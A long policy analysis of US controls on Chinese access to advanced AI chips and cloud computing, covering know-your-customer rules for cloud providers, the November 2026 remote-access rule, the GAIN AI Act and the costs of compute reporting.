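Export controls apply to things that cross a border or change hands abroad. When a foreign customer uses an American cloud service, the customer receives the results of the chip's work, but the chip stays where it is. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

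BIS treats purchases much more strictly than rentals. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer is a branch in another country. A Chinese developer's Singapore branch therefore could not buy a server in Singapore without a license, but it could rent the same server from a non-Chinese owner.

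### Why the duty would fall on American companies

The policy is aimed at foreign customers, but they can ignore a form from the Commerce Department. The reporting duty therefore falls on the cloud company, which holds the evidence and has to obey American law. Banks are in a similar position, and governments have long made them verify their clients' identities under "know-your-customer" rules.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) made the main case for applying know-your-customer rules to computing power. Egan and Heim preferred monitoring to a blanket ban. A cloud company knows how much each customer uses and can cut off access at any time, whereas a chip seller cannot take back an exported chip or control what the buyer does with it. They also expected that under a blanket ban, American cloud companies would lose market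 share while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere.

Cutting off a customer is less useful once training has finished, because a customer that has downloaded its model's weights no longer needs the account. Officials must therefore receive, understand and act on a report while the training run is still going. For a three-month run, this is feasible if the report arrives in the first few weeks. An annual list of foreign customers would often arrive too late.

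### From hackers to AI developers

Trump's Executive Order 13984, signed on January 19, 2021, was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers for their attacks, often through resellers abroad, and moved to new ones before investigators could trace them. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, payments and IP addresses. It also let the Secretary of Commerce forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or in countries where abuse was common.

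Egan and Heim turned the same tool toward AI. Under their scheme, cloud companies would check customers who used more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, look for fraud, and report anyone who matched a "high-risk" profile supplied by the government. They wanted to set the threshold in total operations, because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and can easily convert one into the other. At 40% utilization, a Blackwell Ultra chip performs

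2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour,

so a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours. No cloud company would overlook a sale of that size.

Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a report on large training runs by foreign customers. Commerce combined this with Trump's identity checks in a proposal it published on January 29, 2024. American cloud companies would have had to:

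- establish whether each customer was foreign, and verify the identity of those who were;
- identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning the people who really control it or own at least 25% of it;
- make sure that their foreign resellers ran the same checks;
- report within 15 days when a foreign customer's business could result in the training of a large AI model with abilities useful to hackers.

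The first item affects every customer, even though the rule is about foreigners, because a company has to ask all its customers to find out which are foreign.

The AI report would have been much narrower than the identity check. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, Biden's order applied the report only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, on a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Kimi K3, the Chinese model whose weights carry traces of Blackwell chips, probably took about a fifth of 10^26 operations to train, so a cloud company could have rented out the chips for it without having to report the training run.

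Commerce never finished the rule. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, including its instruction on training reports, but left his own 2021 order in place. An administration could therefore revive the identity checks without waiting for Congress. Reports on AI training would need a new legal basis or a broad reading of the old one.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security chose to license the hardware instead. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, requires a license to export advanced chips, reexport them or transfer them within a foreign country if the party involved has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that will provide a significant amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country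 under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking whom the data center will serve.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS calculates this score by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so it scores 16,000, and the threshold works out as

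12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

That is less than a hundredth of the 100,000 H100s that would have made a cluster reportable under the 2024 proposal. The threshold is at most 300 Blackwell Ultra chips, or about 86 Rubin chips, which fill little more than one rack. The cluster that trained K3 had an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, so it would have been roughly seven to ten times the limit for renting without a license.

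The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center in Malaysia buys 1,000 H100s for a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese developer, the data center needs a license for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get one. BIS will decide each application on its merits, so the rule does not ban the business outright.

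A potentially important exemption from the license requirement covers "commercial recommender systems", the software that online stores and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. Some of the Chinese companies that run the largest recommender systems, such as Alibaba, also develop leading AI models. A data center operator relying on the exemption would have to know which of the two its customer was working on.

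#### Data centers inside the United States

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to "overseas data centers" in its summary of the rule, but its more detailed explanation refers to data centers "wherever located", which could be read to include American ones. The license requirement settles most of the doubt because it applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and BIS's regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within a foreign country. If an American company buys chips in Texas, installs them in Ohio and rents them to a developer in Shanghai, it does none of these things, so it seems to need no license and has nothing to report. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) supports this reading, since it describes the rule's purpose as preventing evasion through data centers "in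 third countries".

Older restrictions still bar American companies from knowingly supporting foreign weapons programs or military intelligence without a license, even when the chips are in the United States. BIS warned in May 2025 that training AI models for Chinese companies could violate these restrictions. But the restrictions apply only if the cloud company knows about the military purpose, which few customers would disclose.

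The November rule also removed a reason for American cloud companies to question their customers, because it deleted the export classification for model weights. The *AI Diffusion Rule* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced, had listed a "red flag" for companies that helped train certain models for customers with headquarters in restricted countries. That red flag depended on the classification, under which a model trained in Ohio could need a license before its owner downloaded it in Shanghai.

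Under the rule, a company with data centers in Malaysia and the United States would need a license to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese developer, but apparently not to rent the same developer 1,000 H100s in Ohio. Moving the customer to Ohio might be the easiest way to comply. Hawks may not mind this much, because the chips would be on American soil, where the government could order the company to cut the customer off. But the government would first have to learn that the customer was there, and nobody would be obliged to report it. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as closing a loophole, but the loophole remains open for chips in the United States.

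### Two bills that would reach American data centers

The Remote Access Security Act would address the legal problem that BIS identified in 2009. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that the government could control a foreigner's use of a restricted item over a network, as it already controls exports of the item. Commerce could then require a license before a Chinese developer rented chips in Ohio. The bill would not itself require anyone to check a customer's identity or file a report, but if Commerce required licenses, cloud companies would have to identify their customers to know when they needed a license.

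The Cloud Security Act, which House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department if they suspected that a customer associated with an American adversary was misusing their services. According to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), existing law prevents the companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government. That description fits the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which has exceptions for cases such as emergencies and customer consent. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the bill would "require" cloud companies to verify their users' identities, but the provisions its sponsors described only permit reports.

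Voluntary reporting is likely to work less well here than for distillation, because a cloud company earns money from a suspicious customer and may prefer not to investigate, particularly if the customer rents thousands of chips. The bill would still help companies that have already found something worrying but whose lawyers have told them not to report it. A mandatory scheme would need a similar change, or at least a clear statement that the privacy law allows the required reports.

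| Measure | What it does | Size threshold | Covers chips in the United States? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Tells Commerce to write identity rules for foreign cloud customers | None | Yes | Signed, but Commerce never finished the rules |
| Customer-identification proposal (2024) | Identity checks, plus reports on large foreign training runs | 10^26 operations, for the reports only | Yes | Never finished |
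| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the government license remote access | Left to later rules | Yes | Bill |
| Cloud Security Act | Lets cloud companies report suspected misuse | None described | Yes | Bill |
| BIS rule (2026) | Requires licenses for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies | About 750 H100s | Apparently not | In force |

### One check, step by step

Suppose a two-year-old company in Singapore asks to rent 4,000 Blackwell Ultra chips in Ohio for 90 days from an American cloud company that follows the 2024 proposal. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $35 million.

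In an identity check, the customer supplies its registration papers, its directors' passports and its bank details, and the cloud company confirms them. This would stop a hacker with a stolen credit card but not a shell company, which is legally registered and has genuine papers. An order out of proportion to the customer's size is a better clue, but checking passports would not reveal it.

To identify a customer's beneficial owners, the cloud company asks who controls the customer and who owns 25% or more of it. This works if a Chinese developer owns the customer openly. But if the owner is a Singaporean who has signed a contract to train a model for a Chinese developer, every answer could be true and the check would still miss the company that gets the model. The November rule is better worded because it covers "direct or indirect" access and computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese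 company. A domestic rule could borrow that wording and require each large customer to state in writing who will receive the finished weights. The customer could lie, but prosecutors could then charge it with making a false statement.

**Size and pattern of use.** Cloud companies can learn a good deal without reading a customer's code. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, conclude that billing records and basic technical data would probably let them tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how many operations the work has taken. For the Singapore company, the total would be

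4,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations.

The cloud company would not have to file a report, because the total is less than a third of the 10^26 reporting threshold. The order is more than 13 times the threshold for a license by the measure BIS adopted in 2026, but that rule does not apply in Ohio. The customer could train a model on the scale of Kimi K3 in an American data center and pass every check without the government learning of it.

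Lowering the reporting threshold to something like the one in the November rule would fix this failure. Commerce would then receive the customer's name, its owner and the size of the order, and the cloud company would not have to prove that anything was wrong. Officials might already know from an investigation or intelligence that the Singapore company works for a Chinese developer, but without the report they would not know that it had rented 4,000 chips in Ohio.

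#### Resellers and split orders

A reseller rents chips in bulk from an American cloud company and rents them out to others. The American company sees one account, perhaps in the name of a respectable firm, while the reseller knows the actual users. Megaspeed's business with Alibaba shows how useful such an intermediary can be. The 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers to run their own checks, but the reliability of those checks would have depended on the reseller's honesty.

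Technical data can help a little in checking what a reseller says about its customers. One customer training a single model on 4,000 chips produces a different pattern of network traffic from fifty customers using 80 chips each, because all 4,000 chips constantly exchange data. If a reseller says it has many small users but the traffic looks like one enormous job, the American company has good reason to ask who is running it.

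Splitting an order among several companies is harder to detect. A developer could rent 700 H100s at each of five unconnected data centers. Each group would score 11.2 million, just under the threshold in the November rule, although together they would score more than four times the threshold. BIS adds up the chips in data centers that share work over a network, but it counts unconnected sites separately.

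Splitting work among cloud companies would be an awkward way to train one large model, which needs fast connections among all its chips. It would suit work that divides easily, such as testing many small models or writing training data with an existing one, and developers now do a great deal of such work. Egan and Heim recognized the risk and wanted cloud companies to cooperate with one another and the government against evasion, with official guidance on what antitrust law lets them share. As with distillation, reporting to a single office would be simpler, but officials can add up only the orders reported to them. To catch a developer that splits its work among five providers, they have to set the reporting threshold at no more than a fifth of the amount that worries them.

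#### What the cloud company cannot see

Cloud customers expect the provider not to read their code and data, and many would leave if it did. Heim and colleagues accept this limit and write that, without direct access to the code and data, a provider cannot currently verify what data a customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. They also write that making workload classification robust against evasion is an unsolved problem, so a customer may be able to disguise a training run.

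This matters most for rules that depend on a model's purpose. The 2024 proposal concerned models that hackers could use, but a cloud company has no practical way to judge that, so it would have had to use the number of operations as a proxy. The exemption for recommender systems creates the opposite problem, because a customer has to show that its work is harmless. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", in which hardware keeps data secret even from the machine's owner, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. Until then, a cloud company can report with some confidence who is renting and how much, but has to take the customer's word for what the model is for.

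### From foreign renters to American labs

Even complete and accurate reports on foreign customers would not cover American AI developers. Officials would learn that a company in Singapore had rented 4,000 chips, but not that Anthropic was training a far stronger model on chips in Amazon's data centers. The reports would leave out nearly all of the most capable models, so they would do little for someone who supports compute reporting mainly to oversee those models.

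The reporting system would be easy to extend to domestic customers, however. To find its foreign customers, a cloud company must identify all its customers, and it already measures each one's usage for billing. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies also record and verify domestic customers who use computing power on the scale of frontier training. Like Chaudhry's proposed chip registry, these records would give officials a second source to compare with developers' own reports, which Heim and colleagues warn may be unreliable.

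This reporting would still miss some of the largest developers, because Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train on chips they own. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could monitor and record their own internal use, and Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not be able to avoid the rules by calling its use internal. Both ideas are sensible, but a company reporting on itself is in effect filing a developer report or a cluster report, without the independent check that makes a cloud company's report valuable to officials.

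Extending the check to domestic customers would also need a different justification, such as the risk that model weights will be stolen or the government's need to know who has the most dangerous models. The foreign-customer check rests on the premise that America should not rent China what it refuses to sell China, which gives no reason to report on OpenAI. A hawk can without contradiction support the check and oppose extending it, or oppose the check for fear that a later Congress would extend it.

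## Informing export policy

Besides enforcing the limits on China's access to American chips, BIS has to decide what those limits should be. Advocates of compute reporting argue that it cannot decide well without knowing how much computing power American companies have, lack and use. A chip sold to China might be one that an American lab was waiting for, or one that no American wanted. The argument works only if four claims are true:

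- Good export decisions depend on facts about American computing power.
- Officials cannot get those facts from other sources.
- Compute reports would contain them.
- Officials have the staff and the freedom to act on what they learn.

These claims are stronger for some export decisions than for others. Officials have to decide how powerful a chip China may buy, judge whether a sale would leave American buyers short of chips, and estimate America's lead in total computing power.

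### What China may buy

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, and it is one generation behind Blackwell. BIS had until then presumed that it would deny such licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, offers case-by-case review on conditions that include the following:

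- The chip must score below 21,000 on BIS's measure of total processing performance, exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second, and already be on sale in the United States.
- The exports must not delay any existing or new American order for any of the seller's advanced chips. They also must not divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
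- The seller may send China at most half as much processing performance, in that model of chip, as it has shipped to American customers since the model's launch.
- The buyer must not be a military user or rent the chips to one, and the seller must list any remote users from China and seven other countries or territories.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must check every shipment, though it may test only a sample.

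The policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the country on their way to China. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026) describes the 25% import duty they incur when they enter the United States. The duty gives the US government a share of the sale.

In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made the resulting licenses public. By May 11, BIS had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of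 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), citing the Washington Post, puts Nvidia's share at almost 580,000. Approval does not mean the chips were delivered, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China despite its licenses.

### How powerful a chip to allow

Domestic reports would help least with the performance limit, which BIS seems to have set to include products that the administration was already willing to sell. The limit is 21,000 on BIS's measure. An H200 scores about 16,000, and AMD's MI325X, which BIS also names as eligible, scores about 20,900, just under the limit. A Blackwell Ultra scores about 60,000 in its fastest number format.

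Officials choosing an export limit on its merits would want to know what a Chinese developer could do with a chip of a given speed and how that chip compares with the ones China makes. A list of American clusters does not include this information.

A limit on each chip's performance does not limit a buyer's total computing power. If Tencent received all 150,000 chips, linked them into one cluster and ran them at 40% utilization, it could perform 10^26 operations in about 19 days. Developer reports on what American models can do, and how many operations their training took, could help officials judge whether to also cap the number of chips per buyer.

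### Whether American buyers are waiting

The supply question is where domestic data should matter most. The *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill, would give American buyers priority over buyers in "countries of concern", a group that includes China. Congress left it out of last year's defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it. A sale would go through these steps:

1. The seller announces publicly that it has chips it would otherwise sell to a buyer in a country of concern.
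2. American buyers get at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of them.
3. An American buyer gets preference if it takes "material steps" to complete the purchase within 15 business days of its request.
4. If chips are left over, the seller applies for an export license and certifies that Americans had this opportunity.

The seller must also certify that it has no backlog of American requests for the chip or a comparable one, and that the foreign buyer is not getting better terms. Finally, it must certify that it cannot reasonably foresee that, in the next 12 months, the export will cause a backlog or reduce critical production capacity for American buyers. BIS would have to deny any application without these certifications.

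The January rule already contains a similar condition on American orders, but it does not require a public offer, and a seller that cannot certify faces only a presumption of denial. Its 50% cap also measures scarcity poorly because it counts everything the seller has shipped in America since the chip's launch. A seller that shipped a million chips two years ago could send half a million to China during a severe American shortage without exceeding the cap.

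#### Checking the seller's claim

BIS could check much of the certification without any new report. The bill defines a backlog as documented requests, such as purchase orders, that the seller cannot fill within normal lead times, so the seller already has the documents. The bill exempts sellers from publicly disclosing their customers, prices or delivery schedules, but it does not stop BIS from asking for them in confidence. Under the January rule, BIS may already confirm sellers' certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate".

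The order book can still lead BIS to underestimate or overestimate demand for chips. If a startup tries to rent chips from a cloud company that has none to spare, the startup's need may never become an order to Nvidia. A buyer who hears that chips are sold out may not bother to order. On the other hand, a company may order chips for a building that will not have electricity for another year, or place the same order with two server makers and cancel one later.

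American buyers could tell BIS about delays themselves, but they would be complaining about the company that decides when they get their next chips. A legal duty to report would relieve them of that choice.

Suppose a chipmaker can produce a million chips next year and wants a license to export 100,000 of them to China. Ignoring other countries, this leaves 900,000 for American buyers. The numbers are invented:

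| | No hidden demand | Hidden demand | Chips without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented American orders | 850,000 | 850,000 | 950,000 |
| Further need that nobody has ordered | 0 | 150,000 | 0 |
| Orders for sites with no power that year | 0 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Chips Americans could actually use | 850,000 | 1,000,000 | 750,000 |
| Left over or short after the export | 50,000 left over | 100,000 short | 150,000 left over |
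| Does the order book show a backlog? | No | No | Yes |

BIS would see identical order books in the first two cases, but the export is harmless in one and takes 100,000 chips from American users in the other. In the last case, BIS would have to deny a license for chips that no American could have switched on that year.

The public offer would reveal some of the hidden demand, since a startup or its cloud company could come forward within the 15 days. The bill therefore depends less on compute reporting than it first appears. But the offer would reveal demand only for the chips on sale. American developers may not want H200s but still want the newer chips that the same factories and memory suppliers could have produced instead. BIS would need production figures from the chipmaker and its suppliers to find out whether an export displaces these newer chips, and no report on American data centers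 would contain those figures.

The usual forms of compute reporting would not settle the example either, because neither cluster reports nor developer reports require a company to state what it lacks. To be useful here, a reporting law would also need to make companies report how many chips they have ordered but not received and how many they have received but not switched on. Cloud companies would have to report requests they had turned away as well.

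One clause of the GAIN AI Act comes close to requiring a cluster report. American companies with "trusted" status could send chips to data centers in most countries without the usual licenses if they kept no more than half of their total processing performance abroad. An annual audit or attestation would check this. A company would therefore have to count its chips at home and abroad, although the bill does not require that BIS receive the count.

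#### The dispute over the bill

Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that the bill would hurt the companies it is supposed to help. Foreign buyers will offer less if they know that an American can take over the deal at the last moment, and the public notices would help foreign chipmakers compete. If Nvidia left the Chinese market to avoid this, Chinese chipmakers would take its place. Brookings also considers the certification too vague. A shortage that nobody predicted can look obvious a year later, and a factory problem outside the seller's control could make an honest forecast look false.

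The Brookings objection that matters most for compute reporting is that America is short of electricity rather than chips. Brookings quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, who said in October 2025 that the company had been "short the space or the power". Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said that "maybe the bottleneck is power" but that it might later move to chips.

Supporters reply that American labs want more chips than they can get. In *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*, MacKenzie notes that in late 2024 buyers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said "everything's sold out". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the piece, concludes that chipmakers should sell to American labs first.

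The price objection is strongest when American demand is weak. If Americans are waiting to buy the chips, the seller can sell to them and loses little. Without those buyers, a Chinese buyer has less reason to fear losing the deal, but the procedure still delays the sale by up to six weeks.

The two accounts of the shortage can both be true, because a company may compete for chips that it then cannot plug in. Both also rely on a few remarks that companies made to investors, and companies choose how to describe their own problems. A count of chips that American companies had received but not switched on would be much better evidence, and it could support either Brookings' case or the supporters'.

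### How large the American lead is

Officials also want to know how far ahead America would remain after a sale. Epoch AI put the world's AI computing power at about 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. It also estimated that 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents made up a third of China's total, which implies that China had about 2 million. The United States and all other countries together therefore had roughly 6.5 times as much as China.

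Most of the uncertainty in the ratio of compute outside China to compute inside it comes from the Chinese figure. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips were smuggled, and that range alone moves the ratio from about eight to one to about four to one. A 10% error in the count outside China would move it by only about 10%. Perfect reports from every American data center would therefore improve the figure that officials already know better.

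Export licenses can change the ratio more than such corrections do. An H200 counts as about one H100 equivalent, and an MI325X as somewhat more. If all 880,000 approved chips had reached China and nothing else had changed, China's total would have grown by more than 40%, and the ratio would have fallen from 6.5 to about 4.5. BIS had the figures for that calculation in its license files.

American reports could, however, add information about how companies use their computing power. Suppose American companies spend three quarters of theirs answering users' questions, while Chinese companies spend half of theirs that way. An American lead of 6.5 to one in chips would then be only 3.25 to one in the computing power left for training and research. Neither satellite images nor a cluster report limited to location and capacity could show that split.

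Congress has other sources on the comparison with China. In April 2026, the CIA, the National Security Agency and two departments gave two House committees a classified briefing on how export controls affect technology competition. The chairmen said afterward that the controls had strengthened America's advantage, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026). Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) mentions a bill that would commission a report on China's AI capabilities, the less certain side of the comparison.

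### What Congress would review

The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a role in chip export decisions. As introduced in December 2025, it would have required the government to notify Congress of AI chip sales to adversaries, much as it does for arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). That draft covered chips at least as capable as the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* reports instead that the bill would let most Chinese buyers buy the H20 without a license.

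In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.

Domestic demand could matter a good deal to a decision on an H200 license, but it would not matter to the ban, since there would be no Blackwell licenses to consider. Thirty days is too short to survey American buyers from scratch, so a quarterly report already on file would be useful even if two months old.

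Congressional committee leaders can already get export license files, which contain the seller's account of American supply. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, from the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, explains that the Export Control Reform Act requires Commerce to provide information it obtains in administering export rules when a committee's chair or senior minority member requests it. Compute reports collected under another law, such as the Defense Production Act, might not be covered by that requirement, so a reporting bill would have to give the committees access explicitly.

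### Whether existing data are enough

Officials can get some of the facts elsewhere, but not all of them. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold and to whom, and BIS can require it to share those numbers as a condition of a license. Epoch AI's estimates cover the largest American sites, and public companies report their sales to investors.

Company disclosures are less precise than they look. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in its latest quarter. That would be about 77,000 chips at $31,000 each, the average in the Supermicro case, but 120,000 at $20,000 each. BIS can get the exact count from Nvidia. But neither Nvidia nor investors can reliably tell BIS how many chips American buyers have left in storage or how much demand never turned into an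 order, and the case for new reports rests on those gaps.

### Whether officials would use more

BIS would also need staff to read the additional data. In January 2026, it estimated that 100 more license applications a year would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in all, or 17 minutes per application. An applicant could fill in a form in that time, but could hardly assemble a year of orders and delivery dates for BIS to audit. This somewhat weakens the claim that officials could act on what they learn. However, BIS expected at most 15 companies to file under its 2024 proposal, and a small team could compare 15 reports with one chipmaker's order book.

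Politics is a bigger obstacle to using the data. Trump announced the H200 sales more than five weeks before BIS issued conditions on American supply. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), BIS approved the first licenses in December 2025, before those conditions existed. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. BIS points out that sellers must meet significant security requirements, and it had approved only about a quarter of the chips they requested. That figure does not show whether American demand played any part in its decisions.

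The White House has treated chip sales as part of its dealings with Beijing. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post saying that the AI Overwatch Act would handicap Trump's ability to position America against China (ArcaMax). In November 2026, the administration restricted China's remote access to AI chips on the day Trump left for a trip that was to include a meeting with Xi Jinping, during a fragile trade truce (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

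These decisions also weaken the claim that officials need information about American computing power, at least while a President treats chips as a bargaining tool. Evidence of a shortage would matter more if a law limited the President's discretion. The GAIN AI Act would do this by requiring BIS to deny a license if the seller could not certify that American buyers had come first. Sellers would certify more carefully if BIS could see which American buyers were still waiting.

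## The objection that reporting weakens American competitiveness

Officials who are free to act on compute reports may still not want them. In July 2026, a Republican congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether Congress should scrutinize the agency's policies rather than fund more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", according to S&P Global (2026). Hawks who oppose compute reporting go further, arguing that if America is safe only while it leads China in AI, a reporting requirement that slows American companies makes the country less safe, whatever officials learn from it.

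The objection combines five claims:

- Filing reports is expensive.
- The expense hurts small companies more than large ones.
- Chinese spies would steal the reports from the government.
- Reporting leads to a system in which companies need permission to build AI.
- Congress never meant the Defense Production Act, the law behind the 2024 proposal, for this purpose.

### What filing costs

BIS estimated in the Federal Register that its 2024 rule would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, a plausible average for engineers and lawyers, the cost is

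5,000 × $200 = $1 million a year.

BIS expected at most 15 companies to file. If 15 did, each would spend about 333 hours and $67,000 a year on reporting. The smallest Blackwell Ultra cluster above the reporting threshold has 40,000 chips, which would cost about $1.2 billion at $31,000 each, the average price in the Supermicro smuggling case. A year of filing would add about 0.005% to the cost of those chips.

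Two business groups told BIS that its estimate of the work required for reporting was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said a company would need to involve its lawyers and the teams that run its computing infrastructure, build and test its models, and forecast customer demand. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, said the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work. Neither group gave its own estimate.

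The estimate of 333 hours a year per company is probably too low. That is about 83 hours a quarter, or a week's work for two people. In that time, a company would have to describe its training plans, security and red-team results accurately enough for its lawyers to approve the answers. The Chamber called 333 hours the maximum per company, but it is the lowest average consistent with BIS's figures. If only five companies filed, they would average 1,000 hours each.

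Even if BIS's estimate is far too low, the cost of reporting will not decide who leads in AI. At 20 times the estimate, each of 15 companies would pay $1.3 million a year, about a tenth of a percent of the cost of the smallest reportable cluster.

#### Delay, secrecy and unclear rules

Making companies wait for approval before a training run would cost them far more than making them file reports. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, a day of computing on 40,000 Blackwell Ultra chips is worth $3.8 million, so one idle day at one company would cost nearly four times what BIS expected the whole industry to spend on reports in a year. The 2024 proposal would have required companies to notify BIS of a training run but not to wait for its approval.

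The FRONTIER Act comes closer to causing delay, because a large developer could not work on a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The bill gives the Under Secretary no express power to reject a statement, so the statement is not a license. But a company that forgot to renew its statement would break the law by continuing a training run. A grace period for late renewals would remove that risk.

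The BIS estimate also leaves out the risk of sharing secrets more widely inside a company. Labs often limit how many employees know about a model in development, and a report on the next six months would require telling lawyers and compliance staff, any of whom could leak the plan. Nobody has estimated this risk in dollars, and it may matter more to a lab than the hours spent on reporting.

Some of the burden came from unclear drafting. Both business groups asked whether a company had to report the same cluster every quarter. BIS said in its explanation of the rule that a company with no changes could say so, but the proposed regulation provided a short form only for companies with no reportable activities. CCIA also wanted a standard method for counting computing power. BIS could have fixed both problems without giving up any information it needed.

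#### How often to file

The Chamber asked for annual reports instead of quarterly ones. CCIA would have accepted two a year, with 60 days rather than 30 to answer BIS's questions. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, notes that Anthropic also asked for two reports a year.

Officials would lose little information if companies filed twice a year. Each notice under the proposal covered the next six months, so two notices would still cover the whole year. Officials would miss only plans that a company made after its last filing, and a duty to report major changes would cover those. Annual notices would leave half the year uncovered, which is long enough to plan, train and release a model.

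### Whether small companies lose most

A company has to hire a lawyer and set up a reporting process whether it owns 40,000 chips or a million. These fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's budget, so a reporting law could in principle protect the largest AI companies from competition.

The cost of reporting hardly matters at the thresholds BIS proposed, because no small company can reach them. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours on Blackwell Ultra chips, which would cost roughly $110 million to rent. Even if reporting cost 20 times BIS's estimate, a year of reports would add just over 1% to that. The FRONTIER Act also limits its yearly audits to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. One of its Republican sponsors, Scott Franklin, defends it as focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte,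 Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The objection is stronger at lower thresholds. A cluster threshold of 1,000 H100s, low enough to catch some smugglers, would apply to anyone with about $25 million worth of chips. If an owner of that size had to file the full BIS report, and the report cost 20 times the estimate, it would pay more than 5% of the value of its chips every year, a noticeable expense for a university or startup. Small owners should therefore file a much shorter report, perhaps just the number of chips, their serial numbers and the seller's name.

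Falling prices could have the same effect even if Congress didn't change the threshold. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a run of 10^26 operations would cost under $30 million in four years. BIS planned to update its thresholds, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise them.

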